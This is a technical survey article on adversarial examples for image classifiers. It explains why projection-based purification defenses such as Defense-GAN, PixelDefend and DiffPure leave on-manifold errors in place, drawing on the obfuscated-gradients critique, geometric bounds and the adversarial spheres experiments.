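# On-manifold adversarial examples and the limits of projection-based defenses

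## How does a projection-based defense work?

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a label such as "cat" or "7". Neural networks classify ordinary images very well but can fail badly on deliberately altered ones. An adversarial example is an altered image that is close to an original x and that people still give the same label, but that f labels incorrectly. The perturbation budget ε limits how far an attacker may move the image from x, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers often use ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 255. People barely notice changes this small.

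Attackers usually find these images with gradients. In projected gradient descent (PGD), they compute how the classifier's loss (its error on the true label) changes with each pixel, move the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pull it back inside the budget if it has left, and repeat. Basic PGD is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the classifier and any defense in full.

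The two main defenses against adversarial examples are adversarial training, which trains the classifier on such examples, and purification, which leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans each input before classification. Purification uses a generative model, a network that has learned to imitate the natural images of the task. A projection-based defense purifies an input by moving it towards the set of images the generative model can produce, and the classifier then labels the result. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that the generative model is trained independently of both the classifier and the attack, so a defender can add it to an existing system and hope to stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

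### The off-manifold hypothesis

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Nearly every point in that space looks like static, and only a tiny fraction look like handwritten digits. A digit can vary in ways such as slant and stroke thickness and still be a digit, but there are far fewer of these ways than there are pixels. Researchers therefore commonly assume that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional set, called the data manifold.

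An attacker who can change every pixel a little has hundreds of directions to choose from, and most of them lead off the manifold. Projection-based defenses rest on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, where the classifier saw no training images and its predictions are unreliable. If so, bringing the image back to the manifold should undo the attack. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) still describes typical purification as driving bad samples back to the data manifold.

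The early evidence came from likelihoods. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a PixelCNN on the clean images of CIFAR-10. A PixelCNN is a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and the product of the predicted probabilities gives a likelihood for any image. They then altered test images with four different attacks and, as a baseline, with random noise, changing no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. The altered images had systematically lower likelihoods than the clean ones, although the PixelCNN was trained without information about the attacks or the classifier. To test whether a new image came from the same distribution as the training images, they ranked its likelihood among theirs. If it did, every rank would be equally probable. The ranks of clean test images were almost evenly spread, while those of adversarial images clearly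 were not, though attacks that make smaller changes were harder to detect.

This is decent evidence about where ordinary attacks move images, but weaker evidence about why classifiers fail. Random noise also lowered the likelihood, yet an ordinary network still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly at this budget, compared with none under the two strongest attacks. Leaving the distribution is therefore not enough to cause an error, and Song and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias that many neural networks share. The attacks also optimised only for a wrong label, not for a high likelihood, so the experiment could not show whether the classifier misclassifies some images that lie on the data manifold and keep their true label. Such images would be on-manifold adversarial examples, unlike the off-manifold ones the hypothesis describes.

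### Defense-GAN and invert-and-classify

The most literal projection-based defense uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a latent code z, a vector of k random numbers, into an image G(z), while the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. As training continues, the generated images come to resemble the real ones. The range of G, the set of all images it can produce, is the learned manifold. It has at most k dimensions, far fewer than the pixel space.

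To project an image onto this range is to find the point of the range nearest to it. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, set out the resulting defense in a general form and call it invert-and-classify:

1. Search by gradient descent for the latent code z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared distance between the generated image and the input. Call the result z*.
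2. If G(z*) is still at a distance of η or more from x, reject x as unnatural.
3. Otherwise classify G(z*) and return that label.

The classifier receives the generator's nearest imitation of x instead of x itself. Jalal and colleagues describe this procedure in order to attack it, but *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) made the approach prominent. The distance in step 1 has many local minima as a function of z, so Defense-GAN runs L descent steps from each of R random starting codes, typically with L = 200 and R = 10. Rejection is optional in Defense-GAN, and the defender can use it to detect attacks.

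A well-trained generator can reproduce almost any natural image, so projection leaves clean inputs nearly unchanged. Samangouei and colleagues cite a result that, under ideal training, the average distance from a natural image to the generator's range goes to zero. Adversarial noise follows a different distribution from the training images, and they hypothesise that the generator will fail to reproduce it. In their first tests, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, a one-step gradient attack with a large budget (0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) cut one classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%. Defense-GAN raised the accuracy under attack to 98.8%.

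### PixelDefend

Song and colleagues also built a defense on their PixelCNN. This model has no latent code to search over, so the defender searches the pixels directly for the most likely image near the input, maximising p(x*) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend. The exact problem is intractable, and when Song and colleagues tried a standard gradient-based optimiser, most runs made the image less likely.

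PixelDefend uses a greedy procedure to approximate the most probable image near the input. It goes through the image row by row and replaces each colour value with the most probable value within ε_defend of the original, according to the PixelCNN and given the pixels already set. The radius ε_defend should be larger than the attacker's budget, which the defender does not know. But if it is much too large, every input moves towards the single most probable image and loses its original content. With a radius of 16 on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of an ordinary network under the strongest attack tested at ε = 8 rose from 0% to 46%.

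*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) classifies Defense-GAN as a manifold-based purifier, which looks for the nearest point on a surface, and PixelDefend as a density-based purifier, which moves the input towards higher probability. Despite this difference, both defenses depend on the classifier being able to handle points on or near the right set.

### DiffPure

Most current purifiers use diffusion models, which learn to reverse a process that gradually turns images into noise. DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, runs that process part of the way and then back again. Time t goes from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise), and the defender picks a stopping time t*. The noised input is

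x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n,

where n is random Gaussian noise and α shrinks from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps from t* back to 0. Each step follows the model's estimate of the direction in which images become more probable at that noise level, plus a little fresh randomness. The classifier sees the final image.

The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, but too much of it also hides the image's content. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of noised adversarial images and noised clean images only get closer as t increases. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean original by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. This bound is never smaller than the perturbation, so it describes the harm from adding noise, and the argument that noise helps depends on the result about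 distributions. In their main test on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they used t* = 0.1.

The theorem describes distributions of images, so it does not guarantee that an individual purified image belongs to the same class as the original. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) stress this limit in *NADD*. The reverse diffusion process can produce an image in a neighbouring class, which they call purification error. DiffPure is also less like projection than Defense-GAN is, because it does not minimise distance to the input and gives a different output each time it runs on the same input.

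### The manifold, the model and the search

Arguments about these defenses go wrong when they confuse the data manifold with the learned manifold. The data manifold is the set on or near which natural images lie, and nobody has a formula for it when the images are photographs. The learned manifold is a trained model's approximation of that set. In Defense-GAN, it is the range of the generator G, which may leave out whole kinds of natural image (a common GAN failure called mode collapse) and may include images that no camera or pen would produce. A PixelCNN gives every image a nonzero probability, so its learned manifold is the region of high probability, which has no sharp boundary.

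The projection procedure may not return the closest point on the learned manifold. Jalal and colleagues describe a defender who would like the true minimiser of the distance but uses whatever point gradient descent finds. Samangouei and colleagues' experiments on clean digits, with a classifier trained on the original images, show how much this matters. With 100 descent steps from one random start, the defended system classified 64% of the clean images correctly. Using 20 starts raised this to 98%. The generator and its learned manifold were the same in both runs, so the whole gap came from the search.

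Searching longer did not always help, either. Under attack, the same system's accuracy peaked at about 93% with 400 steps per start and fell to 90% with 1,600, because a longer search began to reproduce some of the adversarial noise. Part of the protection therefore came from stopping early, which the theory of projection does not explain. PixelDefend's greedy search also falls short, because it raises the likelihood of an attacked image but leaves it below that of clean images.

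### Why the first attacks failed

Write g for the whole cleaning procedure, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). To run PGD against this system, an attacker needs the gradient of the loss through g as well as through f. In Defense-GAN, g contains a loop of L descent steps of the form

z_{i+1} = z_i − s · ∇_z ‖G(z_i) − x‖²,

with s the step size. Each new code depends on x directly and also through the code before it. To differentiate the last code with respect to x, the attacker has to apply the chain rule through all L steps, which multiplies long strings of matrices together. Such products tend to shrink towards zero or blow up, the same trouble that afflicts very deep networks. Samangouei and colleagues counted this as a strength of the defense.

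Song and colleagues tried to attack the whole of PixelDefend by unrolling the purification into one very deep differentiable network and running an iterative gradient attack through it. The gradients vanished, and the attack returned images identical to the originals, taking about ten hours per hundred images on one graphics card. With DiffPure, the first obstacle is memory, because ordinary backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of every denoising step. DiffPure is also random, so the gradient from one run may not suit the next. Attackers deal with this by averaging gradients over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers to unstable gradients, memory and randomness.

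An attack that fails for lack of a usable gradient is poor evidence that no adversarial example exists. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this phenomenon obfuscated gradients and found it in seven of the nine defenses they examined from a single conference, including Defense-GAN and PixelDefend. One of the warning signs they list is an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change, since the attacker could then simply substitute a different picture. The original white-box test of Defense-GAN showed this sign. With no bound on the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, the attack fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. The published accuracies therefore reflected the failure of the attack at least as much as the robustness of the defense.

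Their way round the problem is backward-pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defense forwards, so that the classifier sees the image it would really see. On the way back, when computing the gradient, the attacker replaces g with a simpler function that behaves similarly and has a usable derivative. For a purifier the obvious choice is the identity, because a purifier should return an image close to its input. The approximation is then

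∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x).

The attacker cleans the image, finds the change to the cleaned image that would hurt the classifier most, and makes that change to the uncleaned one. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more of them, but the errors matter less over many steps. The simpler function should replace the cleaning step only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both directions against PixelDefend, the attack failed, but BPDA, which uses it only on the backward pass, broke PixelDefend. Related attacks broke Defense-GAN.

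A BPDA attack is only as strong as its approximation of the purifier. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes the usual shortcut for diffusion purifiers, which is again to treat the whole process as the identity because computing the full gradient takes too much time and memory. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, list that version as ineffective against diffusion purifiers. Nie and colleagues' results are consistent with this. At the same budget and the same t*, DiffPure kept 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against BPDA with EOT, but 71% against AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, when they supplied it with full gradients. They computed these gradients by solving a second equation backwards in time, which keeps memory use constant. The two attacks also differ in other ways,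 so the gradients may not explain the whole ten-point gap. *ADBM* (2024) describes even the evaluations up to that time as insufficient, and computes the full gradient by checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all.

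## Why does a perfect projection leave on-manifold adversarial examples in place?

Suppose a defender had the exact data manifold M and a perfect projection P, which maps any input to a nearest point on M. If an input x already lies on M, its nearest point is x itself, so P(x) = x and the defended classifier returns f(P(x)) = f(x). If f misclassifies x, the defended classifier makes the same error. Projection removes only an input's displacement from the manifold, which is zero for an on-manifold adversarial example.

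Athalye and colleagues use this argument against an idealised Defense-GAN. Zhou, Liang and Chen argue in *Manifold Projection for Adversarial Defense on Face Recognition* that the same holds for faces, because a search over latent codes rebuilds the attacked image when the attack is on-manifold. The rejection step of invert-and-classify does not help, because the attacked image is already on the manifold.

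If natural images lie on M, then every test image that f mislabels is an on-manifold error, even without an attacker. After projection, f receives only points on M. If we give each off-manifold input the true label of its nearest point on M, the defended classifier is wrong on exactly the inputs that P maps into E, the set of all on-manifold errors of f. The set of these inputs is larger than E because it also includes the off-manifold inputs that P maps into E.

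*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) gives defenders a valid reason to expect projection to correct a perfect classifier's errors. It models each class as its own manifold, with no overlap between classes, so some classifier separates the classes perfectly. If f is such a classifier, every point it gets wrong lies off M, and projection should correct it. But training does not necessarily find such a classifier, even though one exists.

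### How far the attacker has to move

If f correctly labels an image x on M, and some point of E lies within the attacker's budget ε of x, the attacker can submit that point. P leaves it unchanged, so the attack succeeds.

Now let the attacker submit any x' within ε of x, on or off the manifold. P(x') is the point of M nearest to x'. Since x is also on M, P(x') is at least as close to x' as x is. The triangle inequality then gives

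‖P(x') − x‖ ≤ ‖P(x') − x'‖ + ‖x' − x‖ ≤ 2ε.

The classifier therefore receives a point of M at most 2ε away from x. If f gives every such point the label of x, no attack succeeds. This condition can fail because an on-manifold error lies within 2ε of x, or because a genuine image of another class does. In the second case, the budget ε is too large for the task. If x is a natural image at a small distance η from the manifold, the bound grows to 2ε + η.

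*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) states this argument as a theorem about generative models. The paper turns any classifier f into a new one that gives each input the label f gives to the nearest generated image. The two classifiers agree on generated images. If the smallest change to a generated image that alters f's label while staying on the learned manifold has length d, then the smallest change in any direction that alters the new classifier's label has length between d/2 and d. The upper bound holds because the attacker can still use the on-manifold change.

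All these distances must use the same norm. Defense-GAN projects in the ℓ2 norm, while attackers often have an ℓ∞ budget. Changing each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.3 moves the image by 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 in the ℓ2 norm, so the guarantee applies only if no other label occurs within a radius of 16.8. The bound guarantees nothing for a typical digit at that budget, because even 8.9 is much more than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class (Tramèr, 2021, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*).

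When the nearest on-manifold error lies between ε and 2ε from x, whether an attack can succeed depends on the shape of the manifold. Projection onto a flat manifold never increases the distance between two points, so P(x') stays within ε of x and the attack fails. Projection can increase the distance when M consists of two parallel lines a distance d apart. If an attacker starts on one line and moves slightly more than d/2 straight towards the other, P moves the point the rest of the way, so it ends up a distance d from where it started.

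Geometers measure this risk with the reach r of a manifold, the largest distance from M within which every point has a unique nearest point on M. For the two lines, r = d/2. *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (Arias-Castro and Chau, 2020) quotes a classical lemma that, within distance h < r of M, projection stretches distances by a factor of at most r/(r − h). Setting h = ε puts P(x') within εr/(r − ε) of x, which is a tighter bound than 2ε when r > 2ε. With a reach of 10ε, for example, P(x') is at most 1.11ε from x. *The Chordal Distance Transform of Geometric Loops and its Persistent Homology* (2026) notes that convex sets have infinite reach. For these sets, which include single lines and planes, the bound shrinks to ε. For photographs r is unknown, so the defender has to use the 2ε bound.

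### A worked example in the plane

Let the data lie on the horizontal axis of the plane, so that every natural input has the form (x₁, 0), and let the true label be the sign of x₁. The classifier is

f(x) = sign(x₁ + 10·x₂ − 0.1).

On the axis, x₂ = 0, so f reduces to sign(x₁ − 0.1). It is correct everywhere on the axis except in the interval E between 0 and 0.1, where it labels positive points negative.

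Off the axis, f is much worse. Its decision boundary is a nearly horizontal line that crosses the axis at 0.1, so it stays close to the axis for a long way in both directions. The distance from a point (a, 0) to this line is |a − 0.1|/√101, about a tenth of the distance along the axis to the crossing point. An attacker can fool f at (1, 0) by moving only about 0.09, almost straight down, to just past (0.991, −0.089).

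Projection sets x₂ to zero, which returns that input to (0.991, 0), and f labels it correctly. The defended classifier is sign(x₁ − 0.1) over the whole plane. Its boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0.1, so the attacker now has to change x₁ to change the label.

| Starting point | Distance to an error without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | about 0.09 | 0.9 |
| (0.15, 0) | about 0.005 | 0.05 |
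| (0.05, 0) | already wrong | already wrong |

The defense makes every correctly classified point about ten times harder to attack. If the data are spread evenly between −2 and 2, an attacker with ε = 0.1 can make the undefended classifier mislabel about half of them, but the defended one only 5%. Half of that 5% was already mislabeled before any attack. The defense also creates some new errors. For example, f labels (0.05, 0.1) correctly, but projection moves this input into E.

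Tanay and Griffin (2016) show in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that accuracy on the data does not rule out the weight of 10 on a coordinate that carries no information. If the data do not vary in some direction, a linear boundary can tilt along that direction by any angle short of a right angle. The tilted boundary classifies the data exactly as before but can lie arbitrarily close to them. A little variance in that direction barely changes this. In one of their calculations, the variance in the tilting direction is a millionth of that in the other direction, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data.

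Training can also leave such a weight in place. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies small networks whose training data all lie in a flat subspace. Gradient descent changes only the components of the first-layer weights that lie within the subspace. The perpendicular components keep their random starting values because the training data do not vary in those directions. The paper proves that, when there are enough perpendicular directions, a small perpendicular change to an input flips the network's label. In the plane example, too, every training point has x₂ = 0, so the training loss does not depend on the weight of x₂. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce the problem, and a perfect projection removes it. The misplaced boundary at 0.1 is a separate fault that only a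 better classifier can fix.

Real networks have both faults in different proportions. Fawzi and colleagues trained GANs on two sets of images and measured the smallest change that altered each classifier's label, first allowing any change and then only changes that stayed on the learned manifold. They reported the distance within which a quarter of the images could be made to change label, as a share of the typical length (norm) of an image. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, this was 0.02% with any change and 0.59% on the manifold. By their theorem, perfect projection would raise the 0.02% to between 0.3% and 0.59%, at least a fifteenfold increase. For an adversarially trained network, the distances were 0.20% and 0.83%, so projection would increase the first by a factor of between two and four. For a large network on photographs of house numbers, they were 1.4% and 3.1%, so the guaranteed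 increase is only about 10%. An attack algorithm found these distances, so shorter ones may exist. The measurements also count any change of predicted label, even if the generated image really did turn into another class.

The best case for projection is a classifier with no on-manifold errors. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, show that even such a classifier can have adversarial examples, because classifying M correctly does not determine how it labels the points around M. They define the decision axis as the set of points whose nearest neighbours on M include points of two or more classes. If E is empty, the defended classifier gives every input the label of the nearest class, so its decision boundary is this axis. The smallest distance from the axis to the data is half the smallest distance between two classes, so every attack with a budget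 below that fails.

### What the argument assumes

Defense-GAN's search is inexact. Athalye and colleagues found that it moves even images the generator produced, so P(x) = x holds only approximately. The argument still holds for errors far enough inside E. Suppose the search takes a point on the manifold to another point on it, at most δ away. An error then survives if f also mislabels every point of the manifold within δ of it. In the plane, with δ = 0.02, every error between 0.02 and 0.08 survives. The search may move errors close to the edge of E out of it, but it has the same chance of moving correct points just outside E into it. Noise-based purifiers are further from the ideal. Wang and colleagues find that diffusion models noticeably change even clean images, so the fixed-point argument does not apply to these purifiers as it stands.

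The argument also assumes a fixed classifier f, so it doesn't limit how much retraining can improve f. Retraining changes the error set E and may make it much smaller, and the argument then applies to the errors that remain.

In practice, the premise that fails most clearly is that the learned manifold equals the data manifold. Projection onto the range of G leaves points in that range unchanged, but it moves any natural image that G cannot produce. The move may happen to correct an image that f misclassifies, or it may take an image that f classifies correctly to a point that f misclassifies. The learned manifold may also include images that belong to no class. Jang and colleagues prove that it must, under certain conditions on the noise in the data, when the generator is continuous and its latent distribution has fewer separate clusters than the data manifold has pieces. With an imperfect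 generator, projection is therefore not guaranteed to preserve on-manifold errors or to correct off-manifold ones.

### Could a purifier repair errors on the manifold?

Instead of leaving manifold points fixed, a defender might design a purifier Q that moves natural-looking inputs along the manifold, away from the errors of f. The geometry allows this, but it is difficult because Q would need information about where those errors are.

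Most of the points of M that f labels "cat" are cats, but a few are dogs that f gets wrong. To correct these errors, Q has to move the dogs to points that f labels "dog" while keeping the cats at points that f labels "cat". Because f gives all of these images the same label, Q must itself distinguish the cats from the dogs, on exactly the images where f failed to. The combination f(Q(x)) may well be a better classifier than f, but the improvement comes from Q's own classification.

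If the errors of f were small isolated pockets, a purifier could use a simpler repair that does not look like classification. It could move each input slightly along the manifold a few times and take f's majority answer. This works when neighbouring points usually share a label, which is an assumption about the classes that the defender has added. It does not fix an error like the one in the plane, where E borders the true class boundary, because most small moves from 0.05 lead to points that f also classifies as negative.

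Zhou and colleagues try a more ambitious repair, a purifier built on a variational autoencoder, which is a generative model that encodes an image as a distribution over latent codes and decodes samples from it. The purifier shrinks the input face to 32 by 32 pixels, generates 1,000 faces from codes kept close to the model's typical ones, and outputs the generated face nearest to the input. They assume that attacks move images into less probable regions, both on and off the manifold, and they report good results against both kinds of attack.

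In the plane, this assumption requires the gap in the data to lie at the true class boundary, x₁ = 0, so that moving a point towards higher density moves it further into its own class. Suppose natural points are rare near x₁ = 0 and common further out. A purifier that moves inputs towards higher density would then push the point at 0.05 to the right, perhaps to 0.3, where f labels it correctly. If the density were lowest at 0.1 instead, the same purifier would push the point to the left and could carry it across zero into the wrong class. A density model can hold information about classes, especially if it has seen more data than f, but its designers then need to show that this information is better than the classifier's.

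The closest formal result concerns detection, where the defender may reject an attacked image instead of labelling it, a task many researchers had considered easier. Tramèr proves that a detector robust to attacks of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to attacks of size ε/2. Let x̂ be an attacked image at most ε/2 from a natural image x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches for any image within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds lies within ε of x, where a robust detector never accepts an image it would mislabel.

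This search is too slow to run for a neural network, so the result does not produce a usable classifier. Tramèr uses it instead to check published claims, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector was reported to reach 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Stronger attacks later broke many of the 14 detectors.

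Tramèr's theorem does not cover purifiers, but its conclusion follows directly for a purifier Q that repairs on-manifold errors. The defended system f(Q(x)) already labels every image, without the theorem's slow search or halved perturbation budget, so claiming that Q repairs these errors means claiming that f(Q(x)) is a better classifier than f. This claim can be partly tested without an attack, because the ordinary test errors of f also lie on the manifold. If Q repairs on-manifold errors in general, f(Q(x)) should be more accurate than f(x) on clean images.

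## Do adversarial examples exist on a manifold that is known exactly?

Nobody can check directly whether a misclassified photograph lies on the data manifold, so *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses an invented task with a simple manifold. The data are points on two spheres in n dimensions, both centred on the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each point is drawn uniformly from one of the spheres, chosen with equal probability, and its label is the sphere it came from.

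A classifier can solve the task just by comparing a point's distance from the origin with a threshold such as 1.15. If an attacker changes a point's direction but not its length, the point stays on the same sphere, so it is still on the manifold and its true label is unchanged. Projection rescales an input to the nearer of the two radii and leaves points already on the spheres where they are.

### Searching the spheres for errors

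In the main experiment, n was 500. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They used 50 million different training points, and the network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

They then looked for errors with what they call the manifold attack. It differs from PGD only in that, after each step, the attacker rescales the point to its original length, which puts it back on the sphere, instead of pulling it back inside a budget. The attack starts from a random point on one sphere, takes up to 1,000 steps of size 0.01 and stops at the first error.

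On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from the starting points. The closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart, so most random points were much closer to an error than to any other point in a sample of that size. The attack does not always find the nearest error, so the true mean distance may be smaller.

The distance of 0.18 is less impressive given that the two spheres are only 0.3 apart. Moving a point on the inner sphere 0.15 straight outwards takes it halfway to the other class. However, every error that the manifold attack finds has a definite label, unlike a point halfway between the spheres.

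Gilmer and colleagues also plotted flat slices through the 500-dimensional space, where the two spheres appear as circles. In a slice along random directions, the network's decision boundary ran almost exactly midway between the circles. In a slice through two of the worst errors, the network assigned the whole outer circle to the inner sphere. 20 million random tests missed the misclassified region because a region can contain an entire circle and still take up almost none of a 500-dimensional sphere.

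The attack found errors only in high dimensions. With the same training procedure and a dimension n between 10 and 90, it found none from 100 starting points. At n = 100, it found errors at a mean distance of about 0.7. A failed attack does not prove that there are no errors, but the trend matches a theorem in the same paper.

### Why rare errors can be close to almost every point

Let p be a classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere, E the set of points there that it gets wrong, and d(E) the average distance from a random point of the sphere to the nearest point of E. Gilmer and colleagues prove that, for any classifier with p at least 0.5 and below 1,

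d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The O allows for a constant factor, which their simulations show to be close to 1.

The proof is about how to place a fixed amount of classifier error as far as possible from everything else. By a known result in geometry, the best arrangement is a single spherical cap, like the region around a pole of a globe. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator, so most points are far from it.

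In 500 dimensions, the same cap reaches almost to the equator. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500 = 0.045 in size. Along any axis, the heights of random points approximately follow a normal distribution with that standard deviation. The top 1% of a normal distribution starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap starts at a height of 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10. A typical point has a height near zero and is therefore about 0.10 from an error. Classifier errors with any other shape are at least as close on average.

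The formula gives these limits on the mean distance to an error:

| Error rate on the sphere | n = 500 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.21 | 0.021 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only about doubles the distance, so a classifier that makes any errors on this task can become much more robust only by becoming far more accurate.

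Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three architectures and five sizes of training set, and searched for errors only on the sphere. Whenever a network made enough errors to estimate its error rate, the mean distance was near the maximum for that rate. This held for a network with eight layers and 29 million parameters as well as for much smaller ones. The network with errors at a distance of 0.18 fell somewhat short of the maximum, which is 0.23 for an error rate of 1 in 10 million.

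The result is a problem for projection because the misclassified points have the right length and are exactly as probable as any other point on the sphere. A purifier that looks for improbable inputs therefore can't distinguish them from correctly classified points.

### A network that solves the task perfectly

The theorem does not apply when p is exactly 1, and Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that reached this. It has one hidden layer of 1,000 units that square their inputs. After a rotation of the axes, its output is

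α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where z is the rotated input and the α are coefficients that depend on the learned weights. A positive output means the outer sphere. The network is correct everywhere on both spheres if and only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. If one of them is 1.1, for example, the point of the inner sphere that lies on that axis gets an output of 0.1, and the network assigns it to the outer sphere.

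When the network trained on an unlimited supply of new points, every coefficient ended up within the range. We can therefore tell from the coefficients alone, without running an attack, that this network has no adversarial examples on the manifold. It is a counterexample to the summary of the spheres study in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), according to which adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier.

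When trained on only a million points, the same architecture again made no errors in 20 million tests, but most of its coefficients were out of range. Gilmer and colleagues give two counts of the out-of-range coefficients, 325 and 394 out of 500, and two estimates of the error rate, 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹. Either rate is far too small for random testing to detect. Even at 10⁻²⁰, the theorem caps the mean distance to the nearest error at about 0.4.

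The network can be this accurate despite so many wrong coefficients because a random point on the inner sphere spreads its length over all 500 axes. Each z² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients. If that average is near 0.8, the errors from coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker stops them from cancelling by rotating the point towards the axes whose coefficients exceed 1.

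Training can even spoil a perfect solution. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the network with every coefficient in range. As they trained it, its average loss on test points kept falling while its worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. The training loss rewards confidence on typical points, so the network can become more confident on those while getting rare ones wrong.

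*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that classifies points on the two spheres almost perfectly. It needs only a modest amount of data and also handles adversarial inputs. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, which is 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. If the method links all pairs closer than a threshold just above 1.41, the inner points form one tightly connected group and the outer points stay isolated.

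Some on-manifold errors come from a particular choice of architecture. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) took a network's training points and rescaled each one to the other sphere. The rescaled points are on the manifold and have the opposite label. The network misclassified all of them despite its low test error.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, use the mathematics of infinitely wide ReLU networks to explain why. If such a network has a bias (a learned constant) only at its output, making the input 1.3 times longer multiplies the rest of the output by 1.3, which cannot change its sign. Only the output bias can then put a point and its rescaled copy in different classes, and a large enough bias removed the errors. Bachmann and colleagues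 attribute the failure to this dataset and to the network's reliance on direction instead of length, not to a deeper problem with neural networks.

### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi and colleagues prove a related theorem for a manifold that looks more like the ones in projection-based defenses. They assume that every image is G(z) for some latent code z, whose d coordinates are independent standard normal variables. They also assume that G is smooth, so that similar codes give similar images. In the simplest case, there is a constant L such that

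‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖.

They assume nothing about how the classifier f works. Suppose that f gives no label to more than half of the images. Then the share of images whose label changes within a distance η, by a change that stays in the range of G, is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L this share is 83%. Whether 2L is a small change depends on the length of a typical image as a vector. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that this length is about √d. If L = 1, a change of length 2 is then a fifth of that length when d = 100 and a fiftieth when d = 10,000. Their experiments used d = 100, so the guaranteed changes can be quite large.

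The proof applies the cap argument in the latent space. When codes are normally distributed, the region with the fewest other codes near it, among regions containing the same share of codes, is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Even for a half-space containing half of all codes, more than 97% of codes lie inside it or within a distance of 2. By smoothness, moving a code by a distance of 2 changes the image by at most 2L.

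All the altered images come from the generator, so a perfect projection onto its range returns them unchanged. But the theorem, like Fawzi and colleagues' measurements, counts any change of label. It therefore applies even to a perfect classifier, whose label changes only when the altered image belongs to another class, so that the image is not an adversarial example. The spheres theorem avoids this problem because it counts only misclassified points.

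Fawzi and colleagues argue that because the theorem covers every classifier, including human vision, small changes to images from a smooth, high-dimensional generator must fool people too. If small changes do not fool people, natural images do not come from such a generator.

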